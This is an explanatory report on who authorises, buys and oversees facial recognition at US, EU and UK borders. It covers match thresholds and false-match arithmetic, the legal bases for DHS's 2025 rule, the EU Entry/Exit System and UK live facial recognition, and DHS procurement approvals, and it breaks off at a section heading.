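# Human sign-off on facial recognition at borders: who approves it, who checks it and who answers for errors

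## How does facial recognition at a border work, and where do people approve it?

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Border agencies use it mainly to check that a traveller is the rightful holder of a passport, or to record that a visitor has left the country. A few also use it to look for wanted people in a crowd. The largest user in the United States is Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that inspects people and goods at the border. CBP began taking biometrics (fingerprints, facial images and other measurements of the body) from some arriving foreigners in 2004. By October 2026 it had checked a billion travellers by face, according to *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (McConvey, 2026). In April 2026 the European Union finished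 installing its own border database, which holds facial images. At British airports, automated gates compare passengers' faces with their passport photographs.

Officials approve facial recognition systems at four points: when they give the agency legal authority, when they buy the equipment, when they allow it to operate, and when they act on a result for one traveller. Before the system scans any travellers, someone sets the match threshold, which is how similar two faces must be to count as the same person. That threshold largely determines how often the system errs and whether it makes more false matches or misses more true ones.

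### From a photograph to a match

A camera takes a picture, and software finds the face in it and converts that face into a template. A US government notice in the Federal Register defines a biometric template as a digital representation of a bodily trait, usually a string of characters, that an algorithm generates from an image. *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (Israel, 2020), a study of border systems for a Canadian technology-law clinic, calls the new template the probe and the stored ones reference samples.

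The software then compares the probe with a stored template and produces a similarity score. This score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean "90% likely to be the same person". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms. NIST (2019) cautions that each algorithm has its own scale and that scores from different algorithms are not comparable. An agency that replaces its algorithm therefore has to decide again what counts as a high score.

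That decision sets the threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Two photographs of one person usually score high and photographs of two different people usually score low, but the ranges overlap because people age, grow beards and stand in bad light, and some strangers look alike. Any threshold therefore produces some errors. In a false match, the system reports that photographs of two different people show the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise two photographs of the same person.

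An invented example shows the trade-off between false matches and false non-matches. Suppose a system compares 10,000 pairs of photographs that each show the same person and 10,000 pairs that each show two different people. At a threshold of 0.6, it might make 20 false matches and 50 false non-matches. At 0.7, it might make 2 false matches and 150 false non-matches. A high enough threshold would eliminate false matches, along with nearly all the correct ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, an agency has to change something else, such as the algorithm, the camera or the stored photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a NIST simulation of passengers boarding aircraft, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) found that storing several earlier photographs of each traveller reduced errors considerably.

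Where to set the threshold is only partly a technical question. Grother and colleagues usually set theirs so that 1 in 3,333 searches for a person who was not on the flight would wrongly match someone who was. They calculated that this implied about one false match in every eight flights of 420 people, and said that whether this was too often or too seldom was essentially a policy issue. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that no passenger is booked on the flight, when nearly everyone at a boarding gate is. An engineer can work out how reducing one type of error increases the other, but an official should be responsible for deciding how many honest passengers to delay in order to stop one impostor.

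### Verification, identification and watchlists

In verification, or one-to-one matching, the traveller claims an identity and the system checks it by comparing their face with one stored photograph. An e-gate is an automated barrier that reads the traveller's passport and opens if their face matches the photograph in it. NIST's everyday example of verification is unlocking a smartphone.

In identification, or one-to-many matching, the system compares the live face with a set of stored photographs, called a gallery, to find out who the person is. The traveller need not present a document or give a name. Passengers can't easily distinguish identification from verification, because both involve looking into a camera for a second or two. Official terms also blur the difference. CBP's main service is called the Traveler Verification Service (TVS), and the agency describes its purpose as verifying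 identity, but at airports it searches a gallery, which is identification as this report uses the term.

A watchlist search is also one-to-many, like the search at a boarding gate, but its gallery contains people the authorities are looking for. Grother and colleagues call the boarding gate a case of positive identification, because the person in front of the camera should be in the gallery. A watchlist search is negative identification, because the operator presumes that the passer-by is not in the gallery, as when a casino screens its customers for compulsive gamblers.

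The reversal changes who is harmed by each kind of error. At a boarding gate, a false non-match delays an honest passenger, who can show a passport instead. A false match there can let the wrong person onto an aircraft, or record that a visa-holder has left when they are still in the country. With a watchlist, a false non-match lets a wanted person pass unnoticed, while a false match flags a member of the public who merely resembles someone on the list. That person has not claimed an identity for the system to check and may not know that a search took place. A threshold that is sensible for one use can therefore be quite wrong for the other.

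### Why the size of the gallery matters

Every extra photograph in a gallery is another chance for a stranger to resemble somebody. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the standard calculation. Let *f* be the false match rate for one comparison, and let *N* be the number of people in the gallery, none of whom is the person at the camera. The chance that one comparison does not produce a false match is 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of the *N* does so is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

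1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The expected number of false matches is always *N* × *f*. When *N* × *f* is much smaller than 1, it is also very nearly the probability of at least one false match.

Suppose that *f*, the false match rate, is 1 in 100,000. This figure was not measured on any border system, but it is a reasonable assumption because, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST tests verification algorithms at thresholds that hold the rate to 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. If the algorithm and threshold stay the same and only the gallery size changes, the chance that a stranger falsely matches somebody is about 0.3% for 300 people on one flight and about 63% for 100,000 people, roughly NIST's tentative figure for an airport security checkpoint. For one million people, the expected number of false matches is ten, and at least one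 is almost certain.

An agency can respond by raising the threshold as the gallery grows. To bring the million-person gallery back to a 0.3% chance of a false match, *f* would have to fall to about 3 in a billion, which would cause more false non-matches. Grother and colleagues measured this effect in their simulation. When they held the rate of false positives steady and enlarged the gallery from 420 people to 42,000, the share of travellers the software failed to recognise often tripled. With one of the better algorithms, it rose from 0.15% to 0.49%. That increase is modest for a gallery a hundred times larger, which explains why airports find larger galleries tempting.

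With a watchlist, the number of false matches also depends on how many people pass the camera. If 10,000 passengers at a port are compared with a watchlist of 1,000, again with *f* at 1 in 100,000, the expected number of false matches is 10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 100. If five people on the list are among those passengers and the system spots four of them, officers receive 104 alerts, of which 100 concern the wrong person. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, they would receive about ten false alerts, still more than the four true ones. Most alerts can be wrong even when the error rate per comparison is tiny, because nearly all the passengers are not on the list.

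The formula does not fit every algorithm. NIST notes that a significant minority of one-to-many algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Some adjust their scores so that the false positive rate hardly changes with the size of the gallery, and for those the rate can only be measured in a trial with a real gallery. The false match rate, *f*, also varies between travellers. NIST's fuller calculation uses a separate false match rate for each pair of demographic groups, multiplies it by the number of people from the second group in the gallery, and adds up the results. A traveller therefore runs a higher risk of a false match in a gallery full of people of similar age, sex and origin, and a flight can easily produce such a gallery. An average over the whole population will understate the risk for some passengers and overstate it for others.

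### Four systems in use

TVS keeps its galleries small by using passenger lists. Airlines and shipping companies send U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a manifest of the people they expect to carry. CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025) explains that the agency then gathers photographs the government already holds of those people, from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border inspections. TVS turns each photograph into a template and keeps the templates in a private cloud, a set of remote servers reserved for the purpose. An earlier official privacy assessment, quoted in Biometric Update's *CBP's biometric Traveler Verification Service is working*, specified that the cloud holds the templates and not the photographs.

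When a passenger reaches the camera, the software makes a template from the live picture and compares it with the gallery for that flight or voyage, or for that day's arrivals. CBP owns the cameras at entry. At departure gates, an airline or airport may supply the camera and the staff, but TVS still does the matching.

A gallery built this way leaves some passengers out. Grother and colleagues point out that the government may have no earlier photograph of a first-time visitor, and that the manifest may contain mistakes. A passenger who is missing from the gallery cannot be matched correctly, however good the algorithm, and at the gate the failure looks like any other false non-match. Staff then have to use the passport instead.

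Land borders are harder because CBP receives no manifest for people who cross on foot or in private cars. For pedestrians, it compares the live face with the photograph in the travel document when possible, which is verification in the strict sense. Its rule also allows a local gallery of foreigners who often use a particular crossing. The agency was still running technical demonstrations for private vehicles when it published the rule in October 2025. A year later, *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* (McConvey, 2026) still listed vehicle screening and incomplete exit checks among the obstacles. Face matching has spread faster at airport departures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 32 airports using it at departure in July 2022 (GAO, 2022), and by October 2026 there were 66.

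The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) covers people from outside the EU and its Schengen partners who come for short stays of up to 90 days in any 180. To enrol a traveller on a first visit, border officers scan their fingerprints and photograph their face, and the system stores both in a digital file, according to the Council of the EU's *How the entry/exit system works*. On later visits, officers normally need only verify the traveller against that file, and holders of biometric passports can use self-service equipment where available. National authorities run the border posts, while eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems, developed and operates the central database. eu-LISA's *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026) confirmed that every Schengen country had the system at its external borders by 10 April 2026.

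Britain uses two methods. E-gates, which are part of routine passport control, perform verification on people who present a passport at a barrier. Burt (2026), in *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all*, named UK airports among the operators expanding face recognition in October 2026. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist in real time and alerts staff to possible matches. The British government's page *Live facial recognition in Immigration Enforcement* (2025) describes its use to find people immigration officers are looking for, and announced a trial at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, for the week of 23 February 2026.

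| System | What it compares | Kind of comparison | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Traveler Verification Service | A live face with templates of the people expected on a flight or ship; on foot, with the photograph in the travel document | Identification; verification for most pedestrians | Arrivals at all US airports with international flights; departures at 66 airports; incomplete on land |
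| EU Entry/Exit System | A visitor's live face and fingerprints with the file from an earlier visit | Verification, after a first enrolment | All external Schengen borders since 10 April |
| UK e-gates | A live face with the photograph in the passport | Verification | Routine at airports |
| UK live facial recognition at ports | The faces of passers-by with a watchlist | Identification | Trials, including Holyhead in February |

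### The four points of sign-off

A sign-off here means a recorded decision by an identifiable official that lets a system be bought, switched on or acted upon. Legal authority, the first of the four points, fits that definition loosely, since no single official is responsible for a legislature's vote. Legislators typically set the general power and leave ministers or agencies to write the detailed rules. In the United States, Congress has passed several statutes that require an automated system to record foreigners' arrivals and departures. DHS then issued the rule of October 2025, in force since 26 December that year, which allows it to photograph every foreigner who enters or leaves. The rule also removed wording that had confined biometric collection at departure to pilot programmes and a limited number of ports.

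Buying the equipment involves the people who control the money and the officials who write the specification and award the contract. Wagner (2020), speaking for CBP, told a congressional committee that Congress had authorised up to $1 billion in visa fee surcharges, through 2027, for biometric entry and exit. Kimery (2026), in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*, reported that the agency wanted equipment that could capture faces in motion for Global Entry, its programme for travellers it has vetted in advance. The existing portals require people to stop and line themselves up. The procurement request therefore involves a choice about image quality, which affects errors. Private companies make some of these purchases too. For example, an airline that partners with CBP may buy its own cameras if they meet the agency's technical specifications.

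Senior officials inside the agency usually approve the system for operation, with advice from its privacy or data-protection staff and an impact assessment, a written study of the system's risks to people's rights. Accuracy tests also belong at this stage, as, logically, does setting the threshold, because somebody has to do it before the cameras go live. Agencies may repeat the approval for each new place or use. Global Entry's new arrival process, for example, began at a single airport, as Falconer (2026) reported in *Philadelphia International Airport first to deploy U.S. CBP's new Global Entry*. For live facial recognition, an authorising officer may approve just one particular deployment, in writing.

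The fourth point is the decision about an individual traveller, which is often made by someone junior and short of time. When someone arrives in the United States, a match only establishes identity, and a CBP officer still decides whether to admit the person. CBP usually has no staff at departure gates, so the first person to handle a failed match is likely to be an airline employee, who checks the passport by hand and may call CBP. With live facial recognition, an officer has to decide whether an alert justifies stopping someone.

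The system may accept a passenger without anyone reviewing the match. An e-gate opens when it gets a match. In a test that CBP announced in the Federal Register, a TVS match and correct manifest information fulfil the airline's duty to verify a passenger's identity, so the airline need not repeat the check by hand. If that match is false, no one at the gate has judged it. The officials who approved the system and its threshold made the decision in advance for every passenger.

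## What legal authority does a government need?

A government needs a law that lets it photograph travellers and compare their faces before it can buy cameras for a border post or choose a match threshold. The European Union passed a law specifically for its Entry/Exit System. In the United States, Congress ordered biometric border checks in general terms, and DHS decided to use faces. British immigration officials infer their power to run live facial recognition from a 1971 Act, which predates the technology by decades. The difference matters most when officials want to scan new people or scan for a new reason, because a specific law requires them to go back to the legislature, which they often don't have to do under a general law.

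### The United States: Congress asked for biometrics, DHS chose faces

Congress first ordered an entry-exit system in 1996. The Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act required the government to record each foreigner's departure and match it with their arrival record, so that it could find people who had overstayed their visas. The Act did not require biometrics. In 2000 Congress rewrote the provision, telling the government to build the system from data it already collected and giving it no power to require new kinds.

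Congress brought in biometrics after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the USA PATRIOT Act directed the government to focus on biometric technology in building the entry-exit system. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which is at the centre of most of the present dispute, went further. It requires biometric exit data from every category of person who must give biometrics on entry. In 2007 Congress added a deadline for visitors travelling without visas, and in 2015 it made deploying the technology one of CBP's duties. DHS's final rule, *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), lists eight statutes passed between 1996 and 2015, none of which specifies faces rather than fingerprints or irises.

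By 2004, DHS was collecting biometrics from some travellers on entry. Collecting them on exit was harder because American airports generally have no secure area where officers inspect people who are leaving. In April 2008 the department proposed making airlines and shipping companies collect the exit biometrics. It abandoned the unfinished rule in *Collection of Alien Biometric Data Upon Exit From the United States* (2020).

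Meanwhile the department's own regulations still limited biometric checks at departure to pilot programmes at land ports and at no more than 15 airports and seaports. Yet 32 airports were already using face matching at departure in July 2022. The programme may have outgrown the cap because DHS describes its arrangements with airlines as voluntary partnerships, but that is a weak explanation, since CBP's own service did the matching at every gate.

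DHS's proposal to lift the cap (2020) appeared on 19 November 2020, five days after a federal court ruled that Chad Wolf, then acting secretary, held the post unlawfully. DHS (2021) reopened the comment period for 30 days the following February, under a new president, but did not issue a final rule for more than four years. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the rule, which DHS published on 27 October 2025. One cabinet member therefore approved face scanning for all foreign travellers, relying on statutes that Congress had passed ten to thirty years earlier.

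### What the 2025 rule permits

The rule lets DHS photograph foreign travellers "to determine the alien's identity or for other lawful purposes", with no exemption for children, the elderly, diplomats or Canadian visitors. Those groups are still exempt, to varying degrees, from fingerprinting and other biometrics. Permanent residents count as foreigners, so they must comply too. Someone who refuses on arrival may be found inadmissible, and someone who refuses on departure may be found to have broken the terms of their stay.

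The old wording applied to departures from a "designated port of entry". DHS dropped those words, so it can collect biometrics wherever people leave the country. Its examples are Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, which has a few international flights but no federal inspection facilities, and docks for pleasure boats.

US citizens may decline facial recognition, in which case an airline agent or a CBP officer checks their passport by hand. If US citizens with a second nationality present themselves as citizens of the other country and can't show evidence of US nationality, DHS will process them as foreigners and keep their photographs on that basis.

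CBP had not worked out how to photograph people in private vehicles or on private aircraft, or people leaving by land or sea. DHS promised to publish a notice when it begins any of these on a large scale, describing the process and asking for comments. But the rule already authorizes the scans, so the notices will deal only with method and cost. Comments from people who object to face scans in private cars will therefore bear only on how CBP conducts them.

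When DHS issued the final rule, it again narrowed what the public could comment on. It invited further comments only on the collection process and the costs and benefits of three kinds of entry it had introduced since the proposal, and declared everything else out of scope.

### How DHS answered the public

The department received 320 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. It then adopted the proposal "without substantive modification". Its replies to the legal objections show how much power DHS thinks it has.

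Several commenters complained that "other lawful purposes" was vague and would let the government use border photographs for almost anything. DHS replied that the 2004 Act does not limit the data to recording entries and exits, and that the department may use information it already holds to support other lawful enforcement. DHS more or less conceded that the commenters had described the policy correctly, but denied that there was anything wrong with it.

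Others objected to photographing young children. They cited a provision of immigration law that requires the government to fingerprint and photograph foreigners aged 14 or over in removal proceedings, and inferred that younger children could not be photographed. DHS reads the provision as applying only to removal proceedings and leaving the question open elsewhere. The wording allows either reading, but DHS's is probably stronger, since a duty to photograph one group does not normally forbid photographing another.

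Some commenters feared that the phrase "other biometrics" would come to include DNA, iris scans and palm prints. DHS kept the phrase because it wanted the flexibility to adopt new methods, and promised only that any collection would be consistent with American law. It also rejected claims under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. DHS argued that the government has a legitimate interest in confirming who crosses its border and that a photograph is not invasive.

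DHS said it did not need to discuss the merits of the dispute over Wolf's appointment. The 2020 document only proposed changes and asked for comments, so it had no legal effect that an unlawful appointment could undo.

### Did Congress authorise it?

The critics' case is harder to make for foreign travellers. The 2004 Act requires biometric exit data, and a face that software has measured and compared is biometric data in the ordinary sense. The word "biometric" is broad and does not limit the department to fingerprints. Some commenters argued that Congress had equated biometric identifiers with fingerprints, but fingerprints were just the usual method when Congress wrote most of these laws.

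One commenter had a better argument, based on a 2018 aviation law. It provides that "nothing in this section" permits CBP to expand its use of biometrics beyond what the 2004 and 2007 Acts authorise. The commenter read this as a ban on expansion. Read literally, it only prevents CBP from treating the 2018 section as a source of new power, and CBP keeps whatever power it had before. Still, the clause suggests that Congress saw the 2004 and 2007 Acts as the limit.

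Besides those Acts, DHS cites section 287(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets officers "take and consider evidence" about any person's privilege of entering the country. The department interprets this evidence to include facial photographs. If that is right, it had little need for the eight entry-exit statutes, and the same argument would cover an iris scan or a DNA sample.

The argument from section 287(b) matters most for US citizens, because the entry-exit statutes are about foreigners. In December 2017 Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, asked DHS to stop expanding face scans at departure gates. They wrote that Congress had repeatedly voted for biometric exit checks on foreigners but never for checks on Americans. DHS answers that section 287(b) applies to "any person", including citizens, and that citizens take part by choice.

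The opt-out for US citizens looks like a current DHS policy that the department might try to change by writing another rule. CBP initially considered including citizens in the programme, because running separate processes for citizens and foreigners slows the queue and complicates security. It now has no plans "at this time" to require citizens' photographs. As evidence, DHS cites its withdrawal of the 2008 proposal, which it describes as a plan to take biometrics from US citizens. But the withdrawal notice describes a plan to take them from "certain aliens", so the withdrawal is very weak evidence of how DHS will treat citizens.

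People also need to know they have a choice. DHS acknowledges that some locations lacked adequate signs, and that some citizens have reported being sent for further inspection, or told they could not board, after they declined.

Civil liberties groups took their objections to both DHS and Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research group, submitted its *APA Comments* (2020) to DHS that December. The department answered comments by subject without saying who had made each argument, so its reply to EPIC is spread across the document. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urged Congress to act, backing a bill to stop government use of facial recognition. ACLU (2021) called the technology a threat to civil rights and said the perils were "not hypothetical". This objection concerns the technology's effects on people, so it would apply even if DHS had interpreted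 every statute correctly.

Supporters of the rule instead fault the government for taking so long. Jacobs (2025), writing for the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, called the rule "a necessary step toward fulfilling decades-old congressional mandates". She has a point about the mandate for foreigners. Congress kept passing laws on the subject because successive administrations failed to build the exit system.

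### The 2026 moratorium bill

At present, DHS may use facial recognition if it can find authority for it in general legal language. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, a bill the ACLU endorsed, would bar federal agencies from using it unless Congress had explicitly authorized it.

The Facial Recognition Moratorium Act would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and require states to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants. Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office (2020) announced the first version in June 2020, after reports of police and federal agencies dealing with facial recognition companies. Sponsors tried again in 2021 and in 2023 (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, 2023). Jayapal, Pressley and Representative Rashida Tlaib reintroduced the bill with Senators Markey and Jeff Merkley on 25 September 2026 (Mills, *Facial Recognition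 Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, 2026). All five are Democrats (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026).

Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, identifies the requirement of explicit authorisation as central, and it is the part that matters at the border. Under the 2021 text, an Act of Congress had to describe in detail which agencies could use a system, what type of biometric they could collect and for what purposes. If the new bill keeps that wording, the entry-exit statutes would very likely not meet the requirement, because they do not specify the type of biometric. CBP would then have to ask Congress for the power that DHS says it already has.

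That probably won't happen soon. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and other members want the opposite. The House Intelligence Committee wants CBP to collect more biometrics at land borders so that it can track travellers and "build profiles" (Kimery, 2026, *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics*). The committee's encouragement is not law, but it makes it hard to argue that Congress as a whole is alarmed by how DHS has used the general language in existing law.

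### The European Union: purposes written into the law

The EU authorised its Entry/Exit System (EES) through a single law, Regulation 2017/2226. The European Commission proposed the system in 2016. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect, and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted the regulation on 30 November 2017. Antonio Tajani, then president of the Parliament, signed it alongside a representative of the Council. The regulation applies directly in the participating countries, so national parliaments did not have to create the power again.

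The American statutes require biometrics, while the regulation specifies a facial image, plus four fingerprints from visitors who don't need a visa. Children under 12 give no fingerprints. The regulation also sets who may enter data and how long the system keeps it, normally three years after a visitor's last exit. The system doesn't cover EU citizens, so the American argument about citizens has no counterpart here.

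Article 6 lists the purposes of the EES. Border guards may use it to calculate how long a visitor may stay, find people who have overstayed, check earlier refusals of entry, automate border checks and combat identity fraud. Visa officials may see how an applicant used previous visas, and governments may draw statistics from the records. A separate paragraph adds the prevention, detection and investigation of terrorism and other serious crimes. The list is broad, but it has no equivalent of "other lawful purposes", so legislators would have to add any use that the text doesn't already cover.

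In 2019 the European Parliament and Council passed two regulations linking the Entry/Exit System (EES) with other EU databases on migration and security, which gave officials new ways to search the records. Legislators can still widen the purposes written into a law, but they have to vote on the proposal in public.

Regulation 2017/2226 required every country to start using the system at the same time. By the autumn of 2024 several, including Germany and France, were not ready, and the Commission had no power to let the others begin. An American agency in the same position would have published a notice, but the Commission had to propose a second regulation. That regulation, which the Parliament and Council adopted in July 2025, permitted a phased start over six months and, within limits, temporary suspensions.

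The Commission controls some important details. It sets the technical specifications for the images through implementing decisions, which need no vote in the Parliament. Legislators decided that the EU would compare faces and for what purposes, but largely left the required image quality to officials.

Courts can still strike down a biometric law after a legislature passes it. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice declared invalid a regulation that put fingerprints in national identity cards. The judges found the fingerprinting justified, but ruled that the legislature had used the wrong procedure to pass the regulation. They left it in force while legislators prepared a replacement.

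### The United Kingdom: a power inferred from a 1971 Act

No legislature has voted on live facial recognition at British ports. The power to use it comes from an argument that civil servants at the Home Office, the interior ministry, set out in *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026), a memorandum of about 12 pages. According to its document history, J. Parker, M. Wilkinson and R. Granger drafted and revised it from March 2025 to February 2026, and G. Summers, the senior responsible officer, received the final version. The document history does not list a minister.

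The Home Office accepts that no Act of Parliament deals specifically with facial recognition. It relies instead on the Immigration Act 1971, which makes it a crime to enter the country in breach of a deportation order and lets immigration officers arrest suspects without a warrant. The department reasons that officers can't arrest these people without first identifying them, so the Act must contain an implied power to do so, and that comparing arriving passengers' faces with a watchlist is one way to use that power. The legal basis for the watchlist itself is firmer, because regulations made in 2021 expressly allow immigration officials to use the photographs they hold for immigration and law enforcement purposes.

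To support the implied power, the Home Office cites *New College London*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision about licensing colleges to sponsor foreign students. The court confirmed that the 1971 Act carries various incidental powers to run immigration control. But the memorandum leaves out a condition that Lord Sumption set in the main judgment. Without specific authority from Parliament, the Home Secretary may not adopt measures that are coercive or that infringe people's legal rights, including their human rights.

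This condition is awkward for the Home Office, which admits that live facial recognition interferes with the right to private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, of everybody who walks past the camera, even if the system deletes their image instantly. An interference does not infringe the right if it has a proper basis in law and is proportionate, and the Home Office argues that this one qualifies. It considers the intrusion "relatively low", since ports already have CCTV and passengers expect less privacy there, and it believes nothing less intrusive would work. The implied power therefore depends on the Article 8 argument, and the police lost the leading case on that argument.

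The Home Office falls back on the common law, which is made by judges rather than by statute. In 2019 the High Court held that common-law powers were enough for the police to use live facial recognition. But immigration officers, unlike the police, get their powers from legislation, and the Home Office cites no ruling that extends the police's power to them. It does deploy alongside a police force, which supplies the equipment and some of the staff, and this may strengthen its legal case.

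### What *Bridges* requires

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in, among Christmas shoppers in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds.

The judges held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion. Nothing made clear who could go on a watchlist or where the force could deploy the cameras, so the interference with Article 8 was not "in accordance with the law". They also found the force's data protection impact assessment defective, because the force had wrongly assumed that the scheme did not infringe Article 8 and so had not dealt with the consequences of infringement.

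The remaining ground was the equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that its software was free of unacceptable bias. The force pointed out that an officer checked every alert before anyone was stopped. The judges did not accept that this met the duty, which concerns what an authority finds out about its system. They also observed that people make mistakes in recognising faces.

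Bridges did not win on every point, as the court agreed with the police that the two deployments had been proportionate. Existing legislation together with clear, published local policies could be enough, and the court did not say that Parliament must pass a specific law. The Home Office relies on this part of the judgment. It has undertaken to publish its criteria for watchlists and locations, and it has prepared data protection and equality assessments. An authorising officer must record that each deployment meets the criteria.

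On paper, that answers the complaint about discretion. The department is less convincing on equality. It relies on the officer who reviews each alert, a safeguard the Court of Appeal found insufficient, and on assurances from police chiefs that someone has independently assessed the software for bias. An independent assessment is closer to what *Bridges* requires, provided immigration officials have looked at the results themselves.

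A more serious problem with rules that a department writes for itself is that it can change them. The February memorandum justified the cameras mainly on grounds of crime, citing breaches of deportation orders and people wanted for immigration offences. It allowed their use for general immigration purposes only "in exceptional cases". By October 2026 Home Office documents described live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The department made this change in its own policy documents. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, criticised the expansion. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in official records could cause the system to flag people wrongly.

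### A British statute on the way

In December 2025 the government opened a public consultation on whether to replace this patchwork with a specific law. It responded on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), and said it would introduce new legislation. In the accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promised an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies.

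The existing watchdog, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards for public authorities, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill covering law enforcement in England and Wales.

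The bill's effect on travellers depends largely on how it defines law enforcement. The announcement is about the police. If the final text also covers Immigration Enforcement, Parliament will at last have voted on face scanning at ports such as Holyhead. That would not include Cairnryan, the Scottish port for ferries from Northern Ireland, unless ministers extend the bill beyond England and Wales. If the bill covers only the police, immigration officers will continue to rely on the 1971 Act and could be subject to looser rules than the police officers working alongside them.

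## Who decides to buy the system, and on what terms?

In the United States, CBP pays for the Traveler Verification Service (TVS), DHS headquarters approves the programme as a whole, and airlines and cruise lines buy many of the cameras. In the European Union, eu-LISA contracts for the central database, and each country buys its own kiosks and gates. These buyers decide many questions that legislators left open, such as whether travellers will notice the camera.

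### How DHS approves a large purchase

CBP's Biometric Entry-Exit programme, which runs TVS, is in the top tier of DHS purchases, those with a lifetime cost of $1 billion or more. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit of 27 large programmes, describes the approvals these purchases needed under the policy in force until late 2025.

| Stage | What officials decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
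| Requirements | What the system has to do | CBP staff who represent its users |
| Decision event 2A | Whether to go ahead, on preliminary goals | DHS Under Secretary for Management |
| Decision event 2B | Firm goals for cost, schedule and performance (the baseline) | DHS Under Secretary for Management |
| Operational testing | Who tests the system in realistic conditions, and how | Director of DHS's Office of Test and Evaluation |
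| Decision event 3 | Full production and deployment | DHS Under Secretary for Management |
| Single contracts | Commitments of $100,000 or more, since June 2025 | Secretary of Homeland Security's level |

The baseline matters most because officials can measure the result against it. If a programme missed one of its goals, its manager had to report the cause and, in serious cases, produce a recovery plan.

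DHS adopted the first baseline for the seaport system in September 2025, the same month it approved full deployment and declared the system complete. CBP was already matching faces at 26 seaports by July 2022, according to an industry letter in the congressional hearing record *Assessing CBP's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2022), and it completed operational testing in fiscal year 2023. DHS policy allowed the stages to coincide, and there was less to learn because the sea system used the same technology as the air system. But goals that officials adopt in the month a system is completed can hardly restrain the people doing the work.

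The air system had a baseline in advance but overran it on both cost and schedule. The programme revised the baseline in December 2019, which ended the breach. Such revisions are common at DHS, where GAO found that 15 of the 19 programmes with baselines had changed them at least once.

In October 2025 DHS dissolved the office that ran this approval process, arguing that this would reduce redundancy. Three months later, officials could not tell GAO's auditors which office would decide whether a programme had breached its baseline. By May 2026 the department was setting up a replacement division under its chief procurement officer. HSToday reported that GAO had earlier found that a change in DHS policy reduced the formal role of contracting officers, who negotiate and sign the contracts, in planning CBP's purchases, including Biometric Entry-Exit.

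The rule about $100,000 commitments has the opposite effect, since it sends even small contracts to the top of the department. It probably adds less scrutiny than it appears to, because someone who has to clear that many contracts can't closely examine the specification of a camera.

### Where the money comes from

Congress originally funded the programme from visa fee surcharges it authorised in 2015. The Congressional Budget Office expected about $115 million a year. In fiscal year 2025 the programme collected roughly $13 million, partly because two federal courts had stopped DHS from charging the fee on visa extensions.

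For some years, CBP mostly kept the existing service running. IT Dashboard's *CBP* (2025), a page in the federal government's public register of technology projects, lists the programme's technology spending for 2025 as $21.35 million. All of it went on operation and maintenance, including about three-fifths on outside labour.

Programme officials told GAO that they had received a one-off $45 million from elsewhere in CBP's 2025 budget and $613 million from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a spending law passed in July 2025. The second sum is about 47 times what the fees raised that year. Officials intend to use it to start work at land borders while maintaining the air and sea systems.

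Congress did not set the $613 million. One bill text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reserved $673 million for biometric entry and exit. The border technology section of the law as passed contains only a single appropriation of $6.168 billion, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025). The Secure America Act, which became law on 10 June 2026, gives CBP $3.45 billion for border technology and screening and lists biometric entry and exit among the permitted uses. Biometric Update's *Congress opens $69.5 billion pipeline for border tech, biometric expansion* notes that the Act assigns no amount to biometric entry and exit or to facial recognition. Congress has therefore approved the purpose twice and left DHS and CBP to decide how much to spend on it.

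### Why CBP chose faces

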